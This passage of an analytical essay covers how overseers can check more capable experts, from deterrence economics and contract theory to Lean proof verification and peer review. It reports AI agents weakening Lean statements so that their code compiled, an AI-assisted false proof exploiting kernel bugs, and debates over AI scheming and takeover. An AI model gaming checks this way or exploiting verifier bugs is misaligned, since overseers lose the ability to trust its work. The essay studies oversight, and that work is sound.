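An expert may still stay honest if nobody knows when the relationship will end, but the chance of it ending makes honesty harder to sustain. Suppose our expert has a 10% chance each year of leaving the profession for reasons other than being caught. Multiplying her discount factor by 0.9 gives 0.855, which cuts the value of her future premium from $1,140,000 to about $354,000. To keep her honest, the overseer now needs a 28% chance of catching her instead of 9%.

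When an expert has no future business to lose, courts can deter her from cheating only if she is able to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people who might cause accidents that cost more than they own. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. In Shavell's model, if people must pay for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care. In the model of cheating, a 10% chance of losing $30,000 deters only gains of up to $3,000. If the expert has neither money nor a career to lose, as may be true of an AI system, no chance of detection, however high, deters a fraud whose proceeds she can keep or spend before anyone catches her.

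Shavell considered several remedies, and each has a cost:

- Compulsory insurance makes people pay for the risks they create. But if the insurer can't see how careful they are, they may take less care than if their own savings were at stake.
- A minimum level of assets keeps out people who can't pay, including some who would have been careful.
- Liability for an employer or parent works if that party has money and can control what the other person does.
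- Safety rules act directly on behavior, but the regulator has to know what to require.
- Prison can frighten people who have no money, but it is expensive for society.

Insurance, employer liability and safety rules work better when someone can observe or control the expert's conduct. An overseer who relies on penalties because she can't judge the work herself may therefore need an insurer or employer who can.

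### Contracts depend on law and custom

A penalty for cheating also requires some agreement about what counts as cheating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that no contract can settle this alone. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but people can't foresee every circumstance, and it would cost too much to write them all down. Courts also can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't verify. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

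Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human mover. If designers reward a robot only for carrying boxes across a room, it will knock over a vase in its path. A person whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, a court might make her pay, her employer might fire her and other people might refuse to hire her. She would probably also feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the duty to spare the vase as an implied term, which the contract leaves out and the community supplies. A checker who compared the robot's work with the written specification would approve it, because all the boxes arrived.

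Larger rewards for the measurable part of a job can make the work worse overall. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work on teachers by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. An overseer who rewards experts for passing a check runs the same risk if the check covers only some of what she wants.

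Shame and guilt differ from a fine in that the cheat suffers them even if nobody finds out. If s is the cost to the expert of her own conscience, she stays honest when

p(F + dr/(1 − d)) + s ≥ g.

Conscience (s) doesn't depend on the chance of being caught (p), so a strong conscience can keep an expert honest even when the check is nearly useless. This complicates the case for deterrence, because some of the honesty that people credit to penalties may come from conscience. Klein and Leffler deliberately left conscience out to see what markets could do without it.

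Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that court damages and exclusion from future business would be hard to carry over to AI, but that guilt had a natural counterpart. Designers could build a system that predicts which actions a community would condemn and counts those actions as losses. Such prediction has become much easier since 2018, and current language models can readily explain why a mover shouldn't break a vase. But designers must also make the system give predicted disapproval enough weight to change what it does. An overseer who depends on this has to find out how much weight the system gives it, and she can't learn that from a single piece of work.

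An AI system can come into conflict with its designers much as an employee might, so a contract may have something to restrain even though the designers choose the system's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that designer and system share a goal in principle. In practice, the reward that designers write down differs from what they want, as with the vase, and the system pursues the written reward.

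### Do results about human agents apply to AI?

Economists have studied such conflicts for decades, and one of them, Robin Hanson, thinks their findings should make people less worried about AI. He was responding to Paul Christiano, who had described a gradual catastrophe. In Christiano's account, AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as high profits or few complaints to the police. Some also seek influence, and people eventually lose control.

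In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents, the extra pay agents can get because others can't see everything they know and do. He expected losses from imperfect agents, including these rents, to grow roughly in proportion to the work people delegate, and the overall gains to grow at the same rate. Research had found that delegation is harder when agents have more hidden information, when results are noisy, when an agent is hard to replace and when agents can easily coordinate. It had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, and most models assume perfectly rational agents yet still predict modest losses. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom. He doubted the child would do worse with cleverer managers, and thought anyone who believes AI is radically different should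 have to argue for it.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued against Hanson that economists mostly study agents whom courts and rivals can punish for gross abuses. The modest losses found in their research may depend on those punishments. Armstrong cited two child kings. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. Within months his uncle and protector had taken the throne as Richard III, and Edward was probably murdered. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days.

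Richard took the crown in public, so in the deterrence model his chance of getting caught was 100%. He no longer needed a protector's income, and nobody could punish him in time to help Edward, though rivals killed him in battle two years later. A better check on his conduct would have made little difference without someone strong enough to act on it.

These cases show that agents can ruin a principal, but not how often it happens or whether the agent's greater ability is to blame. A commenter pointed out that one would have to compare how often advisers depose child rulers and adult rulers. If the rates are similar, the gap in wisdom may not matter much. Another commenter objected to Hanson's evidence on the grounds that a model in which every agent is already perfectly rational can't show what happens as agents become smarter. Economists may therefore have found no effect of intelligence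 because they hadn't looked for one.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature in 2020 and consulted specialists in contract theory. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it chooses. But many people who worry about AI accidents fear that a system will do something its designers never thought of. The standard models exclude such accidents by assumption, so the modest losses in those models are no evidence against such accidents. Carlier and Davidson doubted that modeling a principal who is unaware of some actions would help much, because any disaster in the model would follow almost directly from its assumptions. They also warned that small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions.

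Carlier and Davidson also thought that Hanson had misread Christiano, who told them that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. In it, AI systems could collect ordinary rents, build up influence, and later use it against people. Carlier and Davidson compared this to a worker who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, which a correct theory of wages need not cover.

Carlier and Davidson were more optimistic about enforcing contracts with AI systems of roughly human ability, or with the help of other powerful AI systems. Some contracts need no court because both sides want the relationship to continue, as in Klein and Leffler's market. But an AI system that police and armies couldn't restrain might gain little from working with people again, because it could copy itself or cooperate with other AI systems instead. Carlier and Davidson also argued that people would stop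 using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. A commenter replied that this assumed part of what was in dispute. Another thought enforcement was irrelevant because people will delegate to AI by setting its goals, without a legal contract. That would remove the need for a court, but the designers would still have to set goals that cover the vase.

Hanson replied that one can accuse any theory of resting on unproved assumptions, and that ordinary principals are often unaware of things their agents might do. If existing models explain most agency problems anyway, he saw no reason to dismiss them for AI. He added that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow quickly from their assumptions. Carlier and Davidson granted that the most extreme AI scenarios involve far more unawareness than ordinary life, and that this counts against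 those scenarios. But they thought that a sudden, very large gap in intelligence could produce that much unawareness.

Hanson's argument is strongest for AI systems that courts, competitors or other AI systems can still restrain. For much more capable systems, the economic research he cites offers little evidence either way, and his conclusion depends mainly on who should bear the burden of proof. Armstrong showed that agents sometimes escape all restraint, but left open whether powerful AI systems would. Carlier and Davidson showed that existing economic models leave out much of what people fear about AI, but that doesn't make those fears correct.

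Some researchers now want to use the economics of human agents to design systems in which one AI supervises others. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the approach with a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. The miner has a two-thirds chance of a good find if he works hard and a one-third chance if he doesn't. On a fixed wage he doesn't work hard, and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for him and raises the expected profit to about $1,433. The employer doesn't have to check the miner's effort, but the bonus works only if she can recognize gold and he wants the money.

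Rauba and colleagues apply the same reasoning to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its principal doesn't share. A system may sabotage its work and hide it, which economists would call moral hazard. Or it may conceal what kind of system it is and behave well until people trust it with more power, which economists would call adverse selection. In the second case, a good track record could be part of the deception. Rauba and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a contract with an AI system would be, and they leave to future research how to make reputation and incentives work for such systems.

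## Mathematical proof: can work be checked without trusting its author?

If checkable work can hold experts to account without reputation or penalties in any field, it should do so in mathematics. Mathematicians rarely face a formal penalty for publishing a wrong proof, but a complete proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so in principle a reader can check it without knowing anything about its author. In practice, whether this works depends on how the author writes the proof and on who or what reads it.

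### Referees and kernels

Written proofs leave out most of their steps. An author writes "it follows that" and expects a trained reader to fill the gap, so a referee needs almost as much knowledge as the author and can still miss an error. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent years checking it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right.

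Hales then led a project to turn the argument into a formal proof, one that a computer has checked step by step down to the basic rules of logic. The proof took about 20 person-years and is about 500,000 lines long (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Lean is the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians. A small trusted program called the kernel decides whether to accept each untrusted proof (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). Lean treats every statement as a type, roughly a category of objects, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function f that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so if a is a proof of A, f(a) is a proof of B. To check this step, the kernel looks up what type of input f takes, confirms that a has that type, and concludes that f(a) proves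 B. This doesn't require knowing what A and B are about. A long proof consists of millions of such steps, and the kernel applies the same few rules to each. As with a factorization, the result of the check doesn't depend on who supplied the steps or why.

The kernel therefore provides soundness. Completeness used to be the laborious part, because the kernel rejects even a correct proof until someone has spelled out every step, which took 20 person-years in Hales's case. AI has greatly reduced that labor. Hales notes that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its models had written in 11 days.

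A kernel also lets people check arguments they don't fully understand. Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading number theorists, still had doubts about one of his own proofs. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections. The team members were trained mathematicians, but they knew less about the subject than Scholze did.

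Formalizing a published proof can expose errors that its readers missed. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents to formalize part of a landmark result in quantum computing. Researchers had found a gap in an earlier theorem in this area, which undermined several later results, and had replaced it with a weaker theorem. When Lu and colleagues formalized the replacement, they had to correct two of its conditions and several errors in its intermediate bounds. The theorem held with these corrections, and they also improved it.

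### Four checks on the Riemann proof

No referee could have read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude. He released the code and a short note, but no paper. In the note, he put the written version at over 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release, using four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

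Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. He gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. The mistake is harmless because nobody could prove a false statement, but a mistake that made the theorem easier could lead Lean to accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

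The Riemann hypothesis takes only a couple of lines to state, because Mathlib already defines the zeta function ζ. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the statement. In ordinary notation, it covers every complex number s:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here everyone else had to trust the specialists who had vetted Mathlib. Other theorems require much more vetting. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it. This makes some sense,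 because if the list of groups left out a real one, the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

The second test, whether the code compiles, rules out cruder failures. In July 2025 someone posted a supposed Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) report that it contained 32 errors, including a step that required 2 to be at most 3/2. Its author had evidently never run it. Compiling very long proofs takes unusual hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company gave him access to one with 96 cores. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Sutherland compiled all 175,187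 files at MIT without an error, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a second full compilation at the University of Waterloo. Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose proof they were examining. People without a large computer had to trust such reports, but anyone with one could repeat the work from the published files and expose a false report.

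Code that compiles can still prove something other than the theorem it is said to prove. Its author might have altered a definition the statement depends on, or added an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. To guard against this, volunteers used Lean's *Comparator* program. They wrote a "challenge" file that imported only Mathlib and stated the theorem with the proof left blank, and Comparator tested whether Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. The volunteers had to trust whoever wrote Comparator and the challenge file, though a second tool gave the same result.

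The last test is meant to catch a proof that exploits a fault in the kernel. Sutherland ran the exported proof through checkers that other people had written independently. One called nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer one, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. A false proof would get through only if every one of these programs accepted it, so trust is spread over several groups of programmers. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland used a later version of con-leche.

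Someone who knows no number theory can run the last three tests, and none of the four requires trusting Alpöge or Claude. Specialists were needed only for the statement, which is a couple of lines long and was already in Mathlib. This is about the best evidence there is that a weaker party can check a much stronger one. Such checking depends on a claim that people can state briefly and exactly, in terms they have already agreed on.

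No one learned from the checks why the Riemann hypothesis is true. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. He has also been writing a readable guide with the help of AI. His draft of November 22 was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

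### When the code proves something else

Few readers will apply all four tests to every result. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that the Lean code proved the main result would have been wrong for about one in eight of these papers. Buzzard had no particular reason to expect the other papers to fail, but in mid-November many of them had not yet been through all the tests.

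Even when the code proves the right theorem, the written proof next to it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to put a short argument into Lean. The theorem was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

and the argument was that the left side equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². In fact it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. A user who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have gone on believing a false equation.

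Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much harder case, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean code needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. But the mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to reuse the lemma, because they would need a referee just as they would for a paper without any code.

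Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. Like Wentworth's halting example, this result concerns the worst case. An overseer who finds a statement ambiguous can still send it back, as Christiano suggested, and ask for one with only one reading.

AI agents can also change intermediate statements to get past the kernel. Lu and colleagues had their agents replace placeholders, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", with real proofs. On April 29 the project looked nearly finished, with only one placeholder left, but 114 of the 283 statements they were tracking were still not fully formalized. Some agents had assumed the existence of the object they were supposed to construct. In another case, the paper called for an object close to a given measurement, and an agent had weakened the statement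 until a trivial object in an unrelated space satisfied it. All of this compiled, and the problem was discovered because the intermediate results could not be combined to prove the main theorem. Restoring the proper statements brought the number of placeholders back up to ten. One of the paper's original authors then audited the final theorem. An overseer who rewarded the agents for removing placeholders would have rewarded them for changing the statements in these ways.

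### How a false disproof of Collatz passed two checkers

The kernel can be at fault too. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, attributes the error to two unrelated bugs.

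The bug in Lean's kernel involved definitions that refer to themselves, such as defining a family tree as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler form before checking it. The conversion dropped any detail that nothing else in the definition used, so the kernel never examined it. An attacker could put a meaningless expression in such a detail and use it to derive a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would have "proved" the Collatz conjecture just as easily.

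Nanoda did examine the hidden expression, but it had its own bug. When an expression extracted part of an object, nanoda didn't check that the object was of the right kind. Kumar's disproof contained such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Nanoda's developer had fixed this bug about a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean, so only an outdated version accepted the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

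Using several checkers protects better against accidents than against attackers. Two programs with unrelated bugs will rarely accept the same false proof by chance, but an attacker can look for a bug in each and build a single proof that exploits both. The release notes from Lean (2026) warn of this attack and add that the kernel bug worked even against Comparator.

Paulson (2026), who created a rival proof assistant called Isabelle, is harsher in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He did not know of any case where an independent checker had caught an error of this kind after a kernel had missed it. He also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In systems like his, programmers work outside the kernel to build complicated definitions from a few basic rules, so a mistake there can't lead to a contradiction. He compares this work to breaking rocks and understands why people avoid it. Two days later,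 de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had since used a specialized AI system to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them, which weakens Paulson's point about independent checkers.

Lean's developers fixed those bugs and made the Collatz trick a permanent test for proof checkers. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject it. The developers also began shipping checkers with mathematical proofs of their reliability. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof for one of them, con-leche, shows that whatever the checker accepts has an interpretation in ordinary set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude wrote the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean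 developer.

Anyone relying on con-leche must still trust Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about it, and the compiler that turns it into a working program, which could have bugs. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A bug would have to occur in both languages' compilers to do any harm.

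So far nobody seems to have needed these defenses against a dishonest AI. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But he also says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. An overseer who relied on the models not to exploit these bugs would be back to trusting the proof's author.

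### Is a proof a social process?

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis thought that all this misses what makes mathematicians believe a theorem. In 1979 they argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a theorem earns belief as people read, criticize and simplify its proof and use the theorem in their own work. They opposed the movement to prove software correct. They expected the proofs to be so long and dull that nobody would read them, so this process would never begin.

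DeMillo and Lipton, the two surviving authors, renewed the argument after OpenAI's release in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They object first that a machine can't tell whether a definition is the right one. According to Euler's formula, the corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, always come to 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they worked out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker, since a kernel is software that fallible people wrote and that runs on other software. Finally, they doubt that even a correct proof is useful if nobody can read it, because proofs matter for the ideas that other people can take from them.

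The objection about definitions is serious, and it is the reason for Buzzard's first test. But it is much stronger for some theorems than for others. Mathematicians have used the definitions behind the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, while hardly anyone has looked at Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that, for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". Their paper treats the Riemann hypothesis as an open problem, but the proof of the hypothesis has since passed every checker that has finished examining it.

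When they ask who checks the checker, DeMillo and Lipton get some of the evidence wrong. They blame the Collatz failure on blind spots that nanoda shared with Lean's kernel, but de Moura found two different bugs. They also cite papers that OpenAI withdrew because of errors as a sign that the automated process is fragile. The three retracted papers that Buzzard mentions had no Lean code, so if anything they support machine checking. People did write the kernels, but an error in a kernel is an error in one program, which thousands of people use and some are paid to attack. Fixing it improves the check on every later proof, whereas the next referee learns nothing from a referee's error.

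Hales disagrees with DeMillo and Lipton mainly about what proofs are for. Three days after OpenAI's release, Hales wrote that he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. DeMillo and Lipton care about understanding, and Alpöge's code gave mathematicians very little of it. An overseer deciding whether to accept a result is in Hales's position, because she wants to know whether it is true and can leave it to others to find out why.

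Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different worry in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that have passed Lean, but considers this basically an appeal to authority because he has not convinced himself of them. That is accurate for most people. A shop owner who reads that the Riemann hypothesis is true trusts the volunteers who ran the tests, much as Hardwig's layperson B trusts expert C. Unlike C, however, the volunteers did not need to be experts on the proof, and anyone who doubts them can download the same files and run the same programs.

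### What reputation still decides

A machine check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, but people still decide which proofs to check. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and are almost always wrong. Most get little attention. But Alpöge was a respected number theorist at a leading AI company and had released code that a computer could test, so volunteers spent their day examining it, using some very large computers. An unknown author would probably have waited longer for the same result.

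How long different claims took to examine depended on their form as well as on their authors:

| Claim | What the author released | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, 2026) | 17 million lines of Lean | Volunteers certified it in a day |
| Riemann hypothesis (Masullo, 2026) | 940-page draft | An expert read it for months; readers using AI reported problems within about eight hours of its release |
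| Collatz conjecture, false (Kumar, 2026) | Lean code that exploited two bugs | A Lean user exposed the trick in three days |
| abc conjecture (Mochizuki, 2012) | Four papers, over 500 pages | Experts still disagreed years after publication |

Alessandro Masullo, a young mathematician at Stanford, wrote his proof without AI. His colleague Brian Conrad had been reading it for months and said it was still being heavily revised, according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few people with a 940-page manuscript could get that much of an expert's time. After Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft a year earlier than planned. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people had found problems with the help of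 AI models. AI can therefore speed up the search for errors in ordinary written proofs too. But experts still have to discuss any problem that is reported, and a day without reports would not have shown that the proof was right.

DeMillo and Lipton want authors to have more at stake. They challenge AI companies to pick one important theorem and send somebody to defend it before an audience at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. A company that kept presenting faulty results would lose its reputation. OpenAI instead put its papers on a code-sharing website and, as Friedman points out, listed only the company as author. For a theorem that has passed all four tests, a public defense would add no further evidence that it is true. But more than half of OpenAI's papers came without any Lean code, and readers of those papers have little to judge them by except the text and the company's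 record.

The longest recent dispute over a claimed proof, that of the abc conjecture, shows how much reputation can help a proof gain acceptance when no machine has checked it. The conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with R, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually R is larger than c. For 8 + 9 = 17, R is 2 × 3 × 17, or 102. Occasionally R is smaller, as for 5 + 27 = 32, where it is 2 × 3 × 5, or 30. The conjecture says that c is rarely much larger than R. More exactly, for any exponent k greater than 1, only finitely many cases have c > Rᵏ.

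In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, using a theory he had developed largely alone. An unknown author would have had few readers, but Mochizuki had proved important theorems before, so number theorists held workshops and spent years trying to follow the proof. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. They concluded that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that small changes could not repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating some objects as identical when the theory needs them to be distinct. In 2021 a journal of his own institute published the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Many number theorists remained unconvinced.

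Both sides had excellent reputations, so outsiders could not use reputation to decide whom to believe. They could not rely on publication either. The slides from Lean listed Mochizuki's theory among formalization projects in June 2026 but did not mark it as completed. If somebody did complete it, the four tests would settle whether the abc conjecture is true, and nobody would have to understand the theory or take Mochizuki's word for it. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the people writing the code had misunderstood him, as he said of Scholze and Stix.

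## Peer review: how many faults do readers find?

Most scientific claims can't be checked by a program the way the Lean kernel checks a proof. If a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 400 patients, no program can confirm this from the text. A journal editor from another field can't judge the claim either, so they have to rely on referees.

*The Peer Review Process* (Drozdz and Ladomery, 2024) describes the usual steps. The editor rejects papers that are clearly unsuitable, then looks for at least two referees who know the subject. Each referee receives the manuscript with its tables, figures and supplementary files, and writes a report listing major and minor problems. The editor then rejects the paper or asks for changes, and very rarely accepts it as it stands. Referees can check whether the conclusions follow from the numbers in the paper, but they seldom see the raw data,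 so they mostly have to trust the author that the numbers are real. A drug regulator, by contrast, can examine a trial's records in full.

Editors also tend to ask for less than referees could tell them. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, cite a survey in which more than 200 referees ranked tasks such as looking for bias and comparing a trial's conclusions with its results highest. The 171 editors in the survey ranked these tasks much lower. They mainly wanted to know whether the referee recommended publication and whether the topic was important. An editor who gets only a recommendation is like Hardwig's layperson, with reasons to trust the referee but no evidence about the paper. If the referee instead writes that the patients who got the drug were ten years younger than the others, the editor can check the ages in the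 paper's table.

### Papers with planted errors

Nobody knows how many faults an ordinary paper contains, so nobody can say what share its referees missed. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, therefore planted faults themselves. For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998), they inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential referees. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the journal's editor, reports that of the 221 people who responded, the median referee found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Godlee's team also hid the authors' names from some referees and asked some to sign their reports, but neither measure helped them find more errors.

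Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial at the same journal with 607 referees. They sent every referee the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, adds that they found only about one of the five minor errors, and that between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper.

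These numbers may understate what referees can do. Del Mar and Hoffmann advise a referee who finds a fatal flaw to stop there and report only that, since the rest of the paper no longer matters. A referee who rejected a paper after finding two errors might have found more by reading on. But the referees who did not reject the papers found fewer errors. Some difference is inevitable, because noticing a serious error is a reason to reject. The major error that referees noticed most often was biased randomization, which means that chance alone did not decide which patients got which treatment. Even so, fewer than 40% of the referees who did not reject a paper noticed it, compared with more than 60% of those who rejected one.

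Schroter and colleagues had set up the trial to test whether training helps. One group attended a course, a second taught itself from a package, and a third got no training. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group at first, but this advantage had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors.

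Adding a statistician as a referee looks more promising than training referees. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomized trials and found that training did not improve referees' reports, but adding a statistician improved the final papers. The result for statisticians comes from only two small trials, both at the same medical journal.

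### What three referees find together

Editors use several referees in the hope that one will notice what another misses. Suppose each referee finds a share p of the errors, and one referee's success with an error has no bearing on whether the others find it. Together, n referees then find

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Referees found 29% of the major errors in Schroter's first paper. At that rate, three independent referees would together find about 64% of them (1 − 0.71³), and ten would find 97%.

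Real referees do worse, because an error that is hard for one of them to spot is usually hard for the others too. Suppose three of the nine errors are fairly easy, with each referee having a 67% chance of finding each one, and the other six are hard, with a 10% chance. Each referee still finds 29% of the errors on average. But three referees find 96% of the easy errors and only 27% of the hard ones, or about 50% overall. Ten referees find 77%, compared with 97% if all the errors were equally hard to spot. If nobody in the field knows to look for a certain kind of error, adding more referees will not catch it.

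Schroter's trial suggests that real errors differ in this way, since biased randomization was the most frequently noticed error in all three papers. Referees can also share expectations that make them less careful. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from an association of science editors, summarizes an experiment with two versions of a medical trial that differed only in whether they reported a positive result or no difference between treatments. The 210 referees found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's methods higher, although the methods were the same. A dishonest author could exploit this by attaching a bad method to a welcome result. Adding a statistician to two doctors probably helps because her blind spots are different from theirs.

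### When two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that Leike used to argue that evaluation is easy, has twice tested how much its reviewers agree. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as chairs of the 2014 conference and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Two independent committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (25.9%). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers, and reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%). Leike cited this result as 77% agreement. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement that year.

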